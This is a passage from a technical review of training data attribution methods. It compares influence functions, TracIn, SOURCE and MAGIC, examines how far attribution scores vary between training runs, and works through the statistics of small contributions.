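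A separate data selection experiment supports this pattern. At each step, the researchers chose texts whose gradients pointed in the same direction as a validation batch's gradients. Doing this only in the early phase, which was less than 4% of training, gave about half the gain of doing it throughout. Doing it only in the early and late phases gave nearly all of the gain. The selection used ordinary gradient similarity, so this test doesn't depend on the embeddings.

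The curve itself is less certain because it shows scores divided by the learning rate, which removes much of the difference that order makes. In the two-copy example, this division would reduce the ratio of the unrolled scores from 9 to 1.8. The late rise therefore overstates what late texts contribute if the learning rate has fallen by then. The method also uses the SGD formula in place of Adam's, which Deng and colleagues found to rank effects poorly, with errors that build up over the remaining steps. These errors have the most steps to build up in scores from the opening phase. The paper proves that the error stays bounded however long training lasts if the learning rate is small enough, but a bounded error can still be larger than the effect of one text.

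Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, obtained a very different curve. They measured how far each text's update moved the parameters towards their final values, using 18 training runs of Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average movement was largest around step 40,000 of 143,000. The share of texts that moved the model away from its final parameters was at most about 1% before about step 70,000, and rose to 8–10% near the end. Literature ranked relatively high early in training, and science and technology ranked high later.

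The middle of training has little influence by one measure and the most by the other. The two results are compatible because Nishida and colleagues credit each update with how far it moved the parameters, even if later texts would have moved them there anyway. Parameters can also move a long way without changing the predictions on a given query. When the researchers computed TracIn-style scores for four subject areas, the results depended on the subject, and the shift from literature to science did not appear consistently. Their distance measure is therefore better suited to describing a training run than to valuing texts for a particular use.

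The pattern of subjects was similar across model sizes and most random seeds. Changing the data order altered it somewhat more than changing the initial parameters did. The pattern is least certain for early training. In the smallest model, scores from checkpoints had a correlation of 0.62 with step-by-step scores early in training, compared with 0.95 late in training.

### Replacing steps with segments

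Unrolling a full run exactly requires the parameters from every step. According to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024), the largest model anyone had unrolled this way had only 300,000 parameters. The paper's method, SOURCE, needs only a few checkpoints. It divides training into segments and treats the average gradient, the curvature and the learning rate as constant within each, which turns the long product into a simple function of the curvature.

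Consider a segment of $K$ steps with learning rate $\eta$. In a direction with curvature $h$, a gap that existed before the segment shrinks to a fraction $e^{-\eta K h}$ of its size. A text used during the segment opens a new gap, which is its average gradient (divided by the number of examples) times

$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta K h}}{h}$$

With 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, the two curvatures from the damping example give these values:

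| | Curvature 10 | Curvature 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an earlier gap that remains | about 0 | 90% |
| Response to a text in this segment | 0.100 | 9.5 |
| Influence function, no damping | 0.100 | 100 |
| Influence function, damping 0.1 | 0.099 | 9.1 |

The damped influence function is close to SOURCE when the damping is $1/(\eta K)$, here 0.1. This explains why the same damping roughly matched 100 steps of retraining in the earlier example, and it means researchers can derive the damping from the training schedule instead of guessing. With several segments, SOURCE can also represent an early text whose effect has faded in the steep directions but not in the flat ones.

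SOURCE averages over the possible batch orders within a segment, so two copies of an example in the same segment still get the same score. It is more useful for separating stages of training. Bae and colleagues trained image classifiers on one dataset and then another, and asked how the first had affected the final model. An influence function has to pool the two datasets, as if the model had learned from both at once. SOURCE treats the stages separately, and it had a higher LDS than every other method. It also did best on networks trained for only three epochs, where influence functions did worse than TracIn.

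The researchers ran SOURCE with six checkpoints, so it took about six times as much compute as influence functions with EK-FAC. The largest model they tested was a GPT-2 with about 120 million parameters. When they removed one example at a time instead of a large group, the correlations dropped sharply for every method, including SOURCE.

### Exact derivatives over short and long runs

MAGIC, by Ilyas and Engstrom, computes the derivative in unrolled differentiation exactly for a single run with all its randomness fixed. Its algorithm, REPLAY, goes through the training steps in reverse. At each step, it restores the model and the optimiser's running averages, calculates how the weight of each example in the batch affected the final query loss, and carries the derivative back to the previous step. The result fully accounts for Adam. To save memory, REPLAY stores only a few states and recomputes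 the others as needed.

MAGIC computes the derivative exactly, but its prediction of what happens when data are removed is still a linear extrapolation. In the two-copy example, it would give 0.81 and 0.09, the same as the unrolled formula. The extrapolation works well when the removed data make little difference. With a random 1% of the data removed, the LDS was 0.96 for a CIFAR-10 classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned with a LoRA adapter. The predictions also had the right size, unlike those of most other methods. They became less accurate as the removed share grew towards 20%.

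Each query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. Training must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in the examples' weights changes the derivative only slightly, and many standard training recipes don't meet this condition. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training for a few hundred steps first and treating the resulting model as the starting point. The texts used in those steps then get no score, although the Pythia results suggest they may be among the most influential.

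Their language experiments covered only fine-tuning. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC on models with 86 million and 152 million parameters, trained from scratch. Half the training data was web text and half was synthetic arithmetic in four formats: worked examples, single arithmetic facts, verbal procedures and code. The 200 test problems required adding and then multiplying, a sequence that never appeared in the training data.

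The calculation failed over the full 30,518-step run of the 86-million-parameter model. The derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% per step as it passed backwards through training. At 0.4% per step, it grows by a factor of about 1.5 over 100 steps but about $10^{53}$ over the whole run, while 32-bit floating-point numbers only go up to about $10^{38}$. Nearly 45% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the size of the derivative made all the scores finite, but their LDS was only 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs, which could easily be chance with 12 removed subsets per run.

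Short windows worked much better. Lee and colleagues started from a checkpoint of the larger model, trained it for 100 more steps on new data, and scored only the data from those steps. They did this at four points before, during and after the model learned to solve the test problems. The median LDS was 0.99 in three of the windows and 0.86 in the one where the model had just begun to solve the problems. A plain dot product of gradients at the starting checkpoint, tested on two of these windows and four from the smaller model, never had an LDS above 0.21.

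The method quickly became unreliable as the windows got longer. In the smaller model, with 256 blocks of text per step, the LDS was 0.57–0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. The method also did badly with small batches, but those tests used more steps, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of batch size and step count.

Even the accurate scores applied only to the run that produced them. When runs used the same blocks but a different batch size, optimiser or damping setting, their rankings had correlations of at most 0.09, and changing the seed gave similarly low values. Results by format were more consistent across runs. Worked examples and arithmetic facts were consistently overrepresented among the highest-scoring 5% of blocks, at 2.1–2.6 times their share of the data for the larger model. They were about as overrepresented among the lowest-scoring 5%, so these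 blocks consistently had large effects, both good and bad.

The average score of each format was close to zero because the good and bad effects largely cancelled. But when Lee and colleagues removed all the worked examples and trained for eight epochs, the model solved none of the 200 problems, compared with 148 after they removed the same amount of data at random. It solved 126 after they removed the arithmetic facts. The worked examples probably mattered so much partly because they had the same format as the test. Even so, anyone who added up the scores would have concluded that the worked examples, the most important part of the data, had almost no value.

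### Scoring many queries with fewer replays

MAGIC needs a separate backward replay of training for each query. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of replays by combining queries. A replay that starts from a weighted sum of query gradients returns the same weighted sum of those queries' scores for every training example. The method runs a limited number of replays on such combinations. After each replay, a forward pass through training measures how closely each query's scores align with the replay's result, and the method uses these measurements to estimate the scores of all queries.

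They offer two ways of choosing the combinations. MAGE minimises the total squared error, so queries with large scores matter most. SPELL gives every query about the same importance, which produces better rankings. They tested both on a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 short passages from children's stories, with 500 queries and 1% of the passages removed:

| Method | LDS, 50 replays | LDS, 100 replays |
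|---|---|---|
| One query per replay | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Random combinations | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| MAGE | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| SPELL | 0.39 | 0.55 |

Full MAGIC, with all 500 replays, reached an LDS of 0.995. SPELL keeps a little over half of that with a fifth of the replays. MAGE ranks less accurately than SPELL but has a smaller total error, so it may suit uses that depend on the size of the scores. Both methods reduce the number of replays, but each replay still has to go back through the entire fine-tuning stage, so they don't solve the problems Lee and colleagues found in longer runs.

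## Measuring how scores vary between training runs

The block rankings that Lee and colleagues computed were accurate for one training run but nearly useless for any other. Anyone who wants to act on a score needs to know how similar it would be in a new run. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model and recalculate the score. Researchers have done this mostly with small image classifiers, and the scores from different runs often had little in common.

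### Changing one source of randomness at a time

The experimenter first fixes a training set and a set of queries. To measure the effect of initialisation, they train several models from different random parameters and keep the data order, batch size and all other settings the same. The models in a second group share their initial parameters and differ only in data order, and those in a third differ only in batch size. The experimenter then scores every training example with each model and compares the scores within each group.

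The simplest comparison is the correlation between two models' scores for the same query, averaged over queries. People usually act on the top of the ranking, and a correlation over all examples can hide differences there, so it also helps to report how much of one run's top 10% is in the other's top 10%. For two unrelated rankings, this overlap would average 10%.

With three or more runs, one can also measure how much a single example's score varies. The earlier article contributed +0.03, −0.02 and +0.02 in three runs, so its mean contribution is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.026. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives a coefficient of variation of 2.6. *f-INE* (2025) uses this measure to compare methods over three seeds. The coefficient becomes very large when the mean is close to zero, so a few examples with tiny contributions can dominate the average across examples.

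Reliability avoids this problem by looking at all the examples together. *Measured or Real?* (2026) defines it as the share of the differences between examples that would reappear with a new seed. For scores from a single run, this is

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{examples}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{examples}}+\sigma^2_{\text{runs}}}$$

where the first variance is between the examples' long-run average scores and the second is between runs for the same example. It is also the correlation to expect between two runs. For some measures of how difficult the images in a CIFAR-100 class are, *Measured or Real?* reports estimates near zero and as low as −0.06, although each score was already an average over two seeds. A true reliability cannot be negative, but the estimate subtracts the noise and with so few seeds it can subtract too much.

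The same trained model can get different scores because TRAK uses a random projection and EK-FAC uses random sampling. Vary and colleagues therefore separate training noise, which makes retrained models differ, from attribution noise, which makes scores differ. Attribution noise includes the effects of both the choice of trained model and the method's random steps. Scoring one model twice with different projections or samples shows how much of the disagreement comes from the random steps alone.

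### Sensitivity in small image classifiers

K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, applied this procedure to a small convolutional network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. They used 1,000 training images and 200 test images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. For each source of randomness they trained four models and averaged the results over the six possible pairs. The middle columns give the rank correlation between the scores of two models:

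| Method | New initialisation | New data order | New batch size | Overlap of top 10%, new data order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.037 | 0.046 | 0.116 | 17% |
| Influence functions | 0.014 | 0.066 | 0.010 | 33% |
| Ideal TracIn | 0.693 | 0.432 | – | 19% |
| Checkpoint TracIn | 0.830 | 0.954 | 0.938 | 79% |

Ideal TracIn has no value for batch size because it requires batches of one example. A second experiment, with handwritten As and Bs, gave similar results. The correlation between runs with different data orders was 0.005 for both leave-one-out and influence functions, 0.497 for ideal TracIn and 0.953 for checkpoint TracIn.

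The leave-one-out result is the most troubling because K and Søgaard measured real effects by retraining. An image that helped in one run was almost as likely to do harm in the next as any other image. The task probably made this worse. The classifiers were right 95–100% of the time, so removing one image in a thousand could have changed the loss on most test images only slightly, and even a little training noise would exceed such small effects.

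The influence functions did no better, and approximating the inverse Hessian cannot be the reason, since K and Søgaard computed it exactly. They noticed that small changes in the damping changed the scores a lot. Two runs shared a third of their top images even though the rank correlation was close to zero, possibly because the same images had large scores in every run but the signs kept flipping. If the same fifth of the images always had the largest absolute scores, with random signs, two runs would on average share half of their top 10% and still have a correlation of zero.

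The gap between the two versions of TracIn arises because the credit in ideal TracIn depends on when training used the image, while the checkpoint version ignores the order of examples within an epoch.

### Why agreement between runs is not accuracy

A score can agree perfectly between runs without measuring what any text contributed. Ranking texts by their length, for example, would give a correlation of 1 between any two runs. Checkpoint TracIn is better than that, but it is stable partly because it ignores when the model saw each text. In every run, it gives two copies of a text equal scores, even though the copies can contribute very different amounts if the learning rate changes between them. An engineer who wants to explain one particular model needs a score that changes when the run changes, so low agreement between runs can be correct, as it was for MAGIC.

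K and Søgaard also ran a test that does not depend on whether scores agree between runs. They added a small mark to some training images of one class, relabeled those images as the other class, and trained models that learned to associate the mark with the wrong label. For marked test images, the marked training images should score highest. With scores averaged over 20 models, every method passed on the digits. On the letters, both versions of TracIn passed, but representer point selection, which compares activations in the last hidden layer, failed even though its rank correlation between data orders on that dataset was 0.934, nearly twice that of ideal TracIn. The cosine of the gradients was also stable, but it did find the marked letters.

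Two stable methods can also contradict each other. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) scored the synthetic training tasks of foundation models for tabular data and compared the scores across seeds and checkpoints. Influence functions had a stability of 0.85 and TracIn 0.80. Summing the scores of all tasks generated by the same mechanism raised these slightly, to 0.91 and 0.84. But *From Behavior to Provenance* points out that such methods can disagree about which tasks deserve high scores, because each defines influence differently. If both are meant to estimate the effect of removing a task, at least one of two conflicting rankings must be wrong, even if both are reproducible.

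### Testing each effect against the noise

A correlation describes a whole ranking, but some training examples may have a reliable effect on particular queries even when most don't. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) looked for such pairs in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*. They treated a training example's contribution to a query as a random quantity that varies between runs, and tested whether its average differed from zero.

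They trained a two-layer convolutional network with ten seeds and kept the checkpoints from the last five epochs of each run, which gave 50 models. They repeated this with each training image left out in turn. One dataset had 150 training images and 900 test images of three different digits, which gave 135,000 pairs of one training image and one test image. The other had 500 training images and 500 test images from CIFAR-10, which gave 250,000 pairs. For each pair they computed a p-value, the probability of an average effect at least as large as the one observed if the true average were zero.

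When the seeds changed the initialisation, the average p-value for leave-one-out was 0.331 on the digits and 0.692 on CIFAR-10, both above the common significance threshold of 0.05. With the initialisation fixed and only the batches changing, the average on the digits fell to 0.025, so most of the noise there came from the initial parameters. A larger model, a vision transformer fine-tuned with LoRA on the same digits, was much noisier, with an average of 0.786 even though only the batches changed. When the small network was trained on all 60,000 MNIST training images, the average over 1,000 pairs was 0.761.

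There is a problem with the test itself. Nguyen and colleagues subtracted the loss of each of the 50 models trained with the image from the loss of each of the 50 trained without it, which gives 2,500 differences. To get the uncertainty of the mean, they then divided the variance of these differences by 2,500:

$$t = \frac{\text{mean difference}}{\sqrt{\text{variance of the differences}/50^2}}$$

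This formula is correct only if the 2,500 differences are independent, but each model appears in 50 of them. With 50 independent models on each side, the variance of the mean shrinks by a factor of only 50, so the formula makes $t$ about seven times too large. The actual factor is smaller than 50, because five checkpoints from the end of the same run are closely related. Some of the pairs that looked reliable may therefore be noise.

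The test has another flaw that works in the opposite direction. If no image had any effect and the test were properly calibrated, the p-values would average 0.5. They average 0.692, probably because the models trained with and without an image started from the same initial parameters. Suppose that two seeds give query losses of 1.0 and 2.0 with an image and 1.1 and 2.1 without it. The image lowered the loss by 0.1 both times. But comparing every model with every other gives differences of 0.1, 1.1, −0.9 and 0.1, which look like noise. Comparing losses only within each seed would have been more sensitive. So the p-values are useful for rough comparisons between settings, but not as error rates.

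Pairs with low p-values appeared in every experiment with a convolutional network, although their number varied widely. There were almost none with the vision transformer. Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution only for these low-noise pairs. The advice is sound but hard to follow, because finding the pairs requires the retraining that attribution methods are supposed to replace.

Repeated scoring with influence functions may be a way to flag pairs that are likely to be noisy using less compute, because the standard deviation of the scores across models correlated well with that of the leave-one-out effects. However, the average scores of the tested methods did not correlate with the average leave-one-out effects in the experiments with all pairs, and correlated only weakly among the low-noise pairs.

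The cosine of the gradients also failed this check. Its average p-value on the digits was 0.003, compared with 0.331 for the effects it was supposed to estimate, and Nguyen and colleagues call it overconfident. Two images can have gradients that reliably point the same way even if removing one of them from training has no reliable effect, because the remaining training images may compensate in some runs and not in others.

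### Self-influence is more stable

An example's self-influence is its score when the example itself is the query. Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova (2023), in *Make Every Example Count*, measured its stability in two language tasks. They fine-tuned the 220-million-parameter LongT5 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers from Wikipedia. They also trained a 60-million-parameter transformer from scratch to translate German into English, using Paracrawl, a very noisy collection of sentence pairs from the web. They trained each model twice, changing the initialisation, data order and batch size together between runs.

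| Method and layers | LongT5: rank correlation | LongT5: overlap of top 10% | Translation: rank correlation | Translation: overlap of top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions, first layers | 0.78 | 78% | 0.73 | 41% |
| Influence functions, last layers | 0.93 | 88% | 0.73 | 51% |
| TracIn, first layers | 0.94 | 80% | 0.87 | 63% |
| TracIn, last layers | 0.95 | 87% | 0.90 | 65% |

These correlations are far above the 0.066 that K and Søgaard found for influence functions, but the two experiments measured different things. In TracIn, self-influence is a sum of squared gradient lengths, so it is never negative and its sign cannot flip between runs. The same is true of self-influence computed with influence functions when the curvature is positive. Self-influence mostly measures how badly the model fits an example, and an odd or mislabelled sentence tends to be hard for any model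 trained on the same data. The result supports using self-influence to look for unusual examples, but it does not show that scores between different texts, which data valuation needs, are equally stable.

The scores were also less stable when the architecture changed. Between LongT5 and a version with 770 million parameters, the rank correlation for influence functions fell to 0.63 with the first layers and 0.43 with the last. Between two versions of the smaller model with different attention mechanisms, it was 0.59 with the first layers and 0.29 with the last. Although the last layers gave the most stable scores across runs, they gave the least stable scores across models, so anyone who computes scores on a small model to clean the data for a larger one would do better with the first layers.

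Bejan and colleagues also show that stable self-influence scores can fail to identify wrong labels. When they shuffled the labels of 10% of the Natural Questions examples, 94% of the wrong labels ranked in the top 30% by self-influence. But among 205 ordinary examples that human experts had checked, none of those with wrong labels ranked in the top 20%, and most had low or middling scores. These natural errors may follow a pattern that the model learned, in which case they would not stand out.

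### Changes in the whole distribution

Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat run-to-run variation as part of what the data determine, rather than as noise that hides an example's average effect. Training on a dataset produces a distribution of possible models, and removing an example can shift that distribution, widen it or change its shape. They define an example's distributional influence as the difference between the distributions of outcomes with and without it, using any chosen measure of difference.

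For a query loss $X$ from a model trained with the example and $Y$ from one trained without it, three such measures are

$$\mathbb{E}[Y]-\mathbb{E}[X] \qquad\quad \mathrm{Var}[Y]-\mathrm{Var}[X] \qquad\quad W_2(X,Y)$$

The first is the average contribution, the second is the rise in variance after removal, and the third is the Wasserstein distance. With equal numbers of runs, this distance is the root mean square of the gaps between the two lists of losses, sorted and paired in order. Suppose three runs give losses of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 with a text and 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 without it. The average contribution is zero and the Wasserstein distance is 0.33. The standard deviation rises from 0.08 to 0.41 when the text is removed, so the text made the outcome of training much more predictable. A developer who trains only one model might therefore value such a text highly.

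To estimate these quantities without retraining on reduced data, Mlodozeniec and colleagues train many models on the full dataset, then use influence functions or unrolled differentiation to predict how each model would change if an example were removed. The predicted models approximate the distribution of models trained without that example. On MNIST, they used influence functions to find training images whose removal should reduce the variance of an output while hardly changing its mean, and retraining confirmed both predictions.

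Ranking groups of data by their effect on variance gives a different order from ranking them by their average effect. For random groups of MNIST images, the top tenth by measured effect on variance shared only 11% of its members with the top tenth by average effect, about what chance would give. Effects on variance are also harder to predict than the demonstration suggests. In a broader test that removed random tenths of the data, only unrolled differentiation, and not influence functions, could predict the changes in variance. The demonstration probably worked because it used images with unusually large predicted effects.

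K and Søgaard conclude that leave-one-out is not a valid standard for judging attribution methods because it depends so heavily on the training run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that it is still valid but noisy, because a single pair of runs gives a very poor estimate of the average effect.

In a test with a small network on the concrete dataset, individual runs varied so much that the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes was close to zero. Averaging over more seeds raised the correlation between the predicted and actual means, to nearly 90% with hundreds of seeds per removed example. The models trained with and without an example used independent seeds, so the result did not depend on matching the runs.

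This answers the objection for the average effect. K and Søgaard averaged over 20 models and still found a rank correlation of only 0.13 for leave-one-out on MNIST, which is consistent with needing hundreds of models. But the unrolled differentiation experiment used a very small problem, so it doesn't show that influence functions would predict the averages equally well in a large network. It also doesn't help someone who has only one model and wants to know how a text affected it.

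### What language model experiments have measured

Vary and colleagues have the best recent data on training noise in language models, though for large groups of texts. They fine-tuned BERT to judge whether a sentence answers a question, and GPT-2 small on Wikipedia text, using 400 random halves of each dataset and 20 seeds per half. For comparison, they trained an image classifier from scratch on 300 random halves of CIFAR-10 with 40 seeds each. They then divided the variance between seeds by the variance between halves. The last column converts this ratio to the correlation one would expect between two single runs on the same halves, using the reliability formula above:

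| Model | Noise-to-signal ratio | Expected correlation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, trained from scratch | 3.43 | 0.23 |
| GPT-2 small, fine-tuned | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.19 | 0.84 |

The fine-tuned language models were far less noisy, which is encouraging for work on fine-tuning data. One likely reason is that all the runs of a model started from the same pretrained parameters. Another is that the change to the data was large. Two random halves of the GPT-2 dataset differ by more than a thousand blocks of text, whereas valuing a single text requires detecting the effect of removing only that text. The vision transformer that Nguyen and colleagues tested also started from pretrained parameters, and the effects of single images were still too small to distinguish from the noise.

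Nishida and colleagues provide the closest evidence for pretraining. They found that the subjects whose texts moved Pythia models towards their final parameters were similar across most seeds, except in a 410-million-parameter run whose loss had spiked during training. But they compared each subject's share of the highest and lowest scores, which can stay the same even if the individual texts with those scores change completely. The ranking of individual texts barely changed when they measured progress towards a checkpoint 3,000 steps before the end instead of the final one, with a rank correlation of 0.997. Both checkpoints came from the same run, however, so this doesn't show how stable the scores would be with a new seed.

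Reinforcement learning adds another source of variation, because the model generates its own training examples, called rollouts. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) trained three models that differed only in their seeds, and tested whether attribution scores could pick out the rollouts that taught a certain behaviour. The behaviour varied in strength from 0.4 to 1.0 over 20 probes. After a correction for fluency, a score based on direction did better than chance for the second and third seeds, and one based only on magnitude did so for the first and third. None of the three runs met the success criterion set in advance.

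Some of this instability came from the sampled outputs rather than from training. When the researchers generated a fresh set of outputs from the second model, the direction score's accuracy fell from 0.624 to 0.526, where 0.5 is chance, and the positive result disappeared. Three seeds are too few to estimate how often such reversals happen, but they show that a positive result from one run and one set of outputs can be due to chance.

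As of December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the experiments of K and Søgaard or Nguyen and colleagues on individual texts across separate pretraining runs of a model with billions of parameters. The result is hard to predict from the small models, because a larger corpus shrinks each text's effect and a single epoch makes the text's position matter more. Part of the experiment would need no new training. The PolyPythia collection, which Nishida and colleagues used, includes runs of a 160-million-parameter model that differ only in initialisation and others that differ only in data order, with 154 checkpoints each, and researchers could score the same texts in all of these runs with TracIn or influence functions. Measuring leave-one-out effects would still require pretraining the model again for every text removed.

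## Why small contributions cannot be given a reliable sign or rank

A larger corpus makes noise a bigger problem, because each text's effect shrinks but the differences between training runs don't necessarily shrink with it. The influence function formula multiplies an example's effect by $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of training texts. If the gradients and the curvature stay the same, a text that contributes 0.001 to a query in a corpus of a million texts contributes 0.000001 in a corpus of a billion. The formula doesn't scale down the variation from random initialisation and data order in this way. Two runs on the same billion texts could still differ by 0.01 in their loss on the query, which is ten thousand times the text's contribution. Nguyen and colleagues found that the variation in scores rose and then fell as they enlarged their training sets, but they attribute the fall to the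 scores becoming small.

### How often the sign comes out wrong

Suppose that someone trains one model with a text and one without it, and that the measured difference in query loss is the true contribution $c$ plus normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The measurement has the wrong sign when the noise outweighs the contribution in the opposite direction, which happens with probability

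$$P(\text{wrong sign}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{|c|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Averaging $n$ independent comparisons reduces the noise to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. A test at the 5% significance level counts an effect as real if the average is more than 1.96 of these smaller units from zero. For the test to succeed 80% of the time (its power), the true contribution has to be another 0.84 units away, so

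$$|c| = (1.96+0.84)\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = 7.84\left(\frac{\sigma}{c}\right)^2$$

| Contribution ÷ noise | Wrong sign in one comparison | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 49.6% | 78,400 |
| 0.1 | 46% | 784 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 32 |
| 1 | 16% | 8 |
| 2 | 2% | 2 |

Detecting a contribution a tenth the size of the noise takes 784 comparisons, or 1,568 training runs, because each comparison takes two runs. If the corpus grows tenfold and the contribution shrinks tenfold, the number of comparisons grows a hundredfold, and each run also takes longer.

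These figures are illustrative and assume normal noise of known size. The last two rows are somewhat too low because a real experiment has to estimate $\sigma$ from a handful of runs. The noise also differs between queries, so Vary and colleagues estimate it separately for each one. The most important assumption is that the measurement is right on average, because averaging reduces noise but not bias.

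Ranks are no more reliable than signs. If two texts differ in contribution by $d$ and each measurement has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, they come out in the wrong order with probability $\Phi(-d/(\sigma\sqrt{2}))$. For contributions of 0.1$\sigma$ and 0.2$\sigma$, this probability is 47%.

Privacy researchers test whether a single text has a detectable effect on a real language model. A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a model was trained on a particular text, usually from the model's loss on that text. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues pretrained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Each model was trained on a random half of a fixed pool of web texts, so they could compare models trained with and without any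 given text. The text itself is the most favourable query for valuation, since training on a text should affect the loss on that text more than the loss on most others.

Hayes and colleagues measured an attack's success by the probability that a text from the training set gets a higher score than a text from outside it. For models trained for one epoch on an amount of data matched to their size, this probability was between 0.547 and 0.699. If the noise is similar for every text, one minus this probability, or about 30% to 45%, is roughly the chance that a single with-and-without comparison has the wrong sign. Larger models were not consistently easier to attack. For many texts, the average chance of correctly deciding whether the 140-million-parameter model had trained on them was close to one half, and the decision could change with the batch order. The conference version, *Exploring the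 limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, describes many of these decisions as statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip.

### Errors that stay when the contribution vanishes

Retraining at least measures the contribution itself. Gradient-based scores have further errors, some of which barely shrink as the true contribution approaches zero.

One cause is cancellation. A score adds up terms from millions of parameters, and a total near zero can be the difference between two large sums. Suppose the positive terms add up to 5.0 and the negative ones to −4.9, and each sum has an independent error of 2%. The score is 0.1 and its error is 0.14, so if the errors are normally distributed, the sign is wrong 24% of the time. Damping makes this worse because it reweights the terms and can flip the sign of the total.

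Terms also cancel between training examples. In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) trained a small news classifier with 21,222 parameters outside its word embeddings. Only 102 of these were biases, numbers that the network adds to a neuron's output whatever the input. Nearly every text affects the biases, with some raising them and others lowering them. Over training, the texts' bias gradients added up to more than their weight gradients (627,206 against 559,142), yet the biases moved only a sixth as far as the weights. The biases therefore made many scores large without changing the model much. When Yeh and colleagues left them out of TracIn, the rankings improved. Removing the texts ranked most helpful then lowered the model's output for the correct class by 0.065 on average, up from 0.036. Vitel and Chhabra's tests on larger models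 showed that cancellation is only part of the explanation.

Random projection adds an error of its own. The usual justification is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. As *GraSS* (2025) explains, it guarantees that the distances between $n$ gradients change by at most a factor of $1 \pm \epsilon$ if the number of dimensions is on the order of $\epsilon^{-2}\log n$. That is a relative guarantee for distances, but the corresponding guarantee for cosines is absolute. The error bound in *Node Similarities under Random Projections* (2024) behaves, for small errors, like a normal distribution with standard deviation

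$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho^2}{k}}$$

where $\rho$ is the true cosine and $k$ the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions and a cosine near zero, this is 1/64, or about 0.016. An error of that size hardly matters if the true cosine is 0.5. If it is 0.001, the error is sixteen times the value and the sign is wrong about 47% of the time. Reducing the error to 0.001 would take a million dimensions.

The error averages out over many random projections, so Sindlinger and colleagues describe inner products as approximately preserved "in expectation", but a stored index normally uses only one projection. The figure of 1/64 also assumes a matrix of independent random entries. A random two-sided projection to 64 × 64 numbers, which LoGra can use, has a larger error in some cases. If two tokens have the same activations and perpendicular output gradients, only the 64 dimensions on one side distinguish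 them, and the error is about 1/8. Averaging over many tokens and layers reduces this error.

The third cause is the straight-line approximation, whose error can be larger than the contribution. Suppose the one-parameter model from earlier estimates 4.99 for a query of 5, and removing a training example would move the estimate to 5.09. The slope of the query loss is −0.01, so the formula predicts a contribution of −0.01 × 0.1 = −0.001, and the example looks harmful. But the loss would rise from 0.00005 to 0.00405, so the example contributed +0.004. The formula fails because the query loss is close to its minimum, where the slope is almost zero and the curvature matters more.

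This error falls with the square of the parameter shift, so it should be negligible for one text among billions, unless training amplifies the shift. Ilyas and Engstrom conclude that when training fails MAGIC's smoothness condition, no method that adds up per-example scores can predict the output well.

### Acting on scores near zero

Cleaning data by dropping every text with a negative score puts the cutoff where the signs are least certain and where most of the texts are. Suppose the true contributions in a corpus are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1$\sigma$, and every score has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then 47% of the texts the rule removes are helpful. Even if the contributions vary as much as the noise does, a quarter of the removed texts are helpful.

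The highest scores overstate the contributions behind them, because a text reaches the top of the ranking partly by being useful and partly because its noise happened to be positive. Under the same assumptions, the best of a million texts scores about 4.9$\sigma$. True differences account for only about 1% of the variance in the scores, so that text's expected contribution is about a hundredth of its score, or 0.05$\sigma$. Scoring it again in a fresh run would also give about 0.05$\sigma$ on average. Real contributions probably have heavier tails than a normal distribution, in which case a few very influential texts would score high because of their real contributions.

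Projection noise alone can put unrelated texts at the top of a ranking. If a million texts had gradients unrelated to the query's and to each other, the highest cosine similarity with the query after projection to 4,096 dimensions would be about 0.076.

Hayes and colleagues' experiment shows this selection effect. Of the 1,000 texts that the attack on the 140-million-parameter model rated most likely to have been in the training set, 287 were not in it, so their contribution to that model was exactly zero. The attack did better than chance, which would have put about 500 such texts on the list, but anyone reading the scores as contributions would have credited all 287.

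Percentage errors also become useless for contributions near zero. An error of 0.01 is 10% of a contribution of 0.1 but 1,000% of a contribution of 0.001. The ratio of two small scores is even less stable, because the denominator can be close to zero or have the wrong sign.

### One passage in a pretraining run

In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) measured the effect of a single text by repeating pretraining. They trained 32 GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on 2.5 billion tokens of web text, with four versions of the run for each of eight seeds. In three of the versions, they replaced one of the 256 rows in the batch at step 200 of 9,536 with a fixed row containing a 194-token passage. One passage told the true story of Jimmie Nicol, who briefly replaced Ringo Starr in the Beatles. Another told a made-up story about a session pianist, and the third consisted of random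 characters. The fourth version, the twin, kept its original row. All four runs with the same seed had bit-identical parameters until the replacement.

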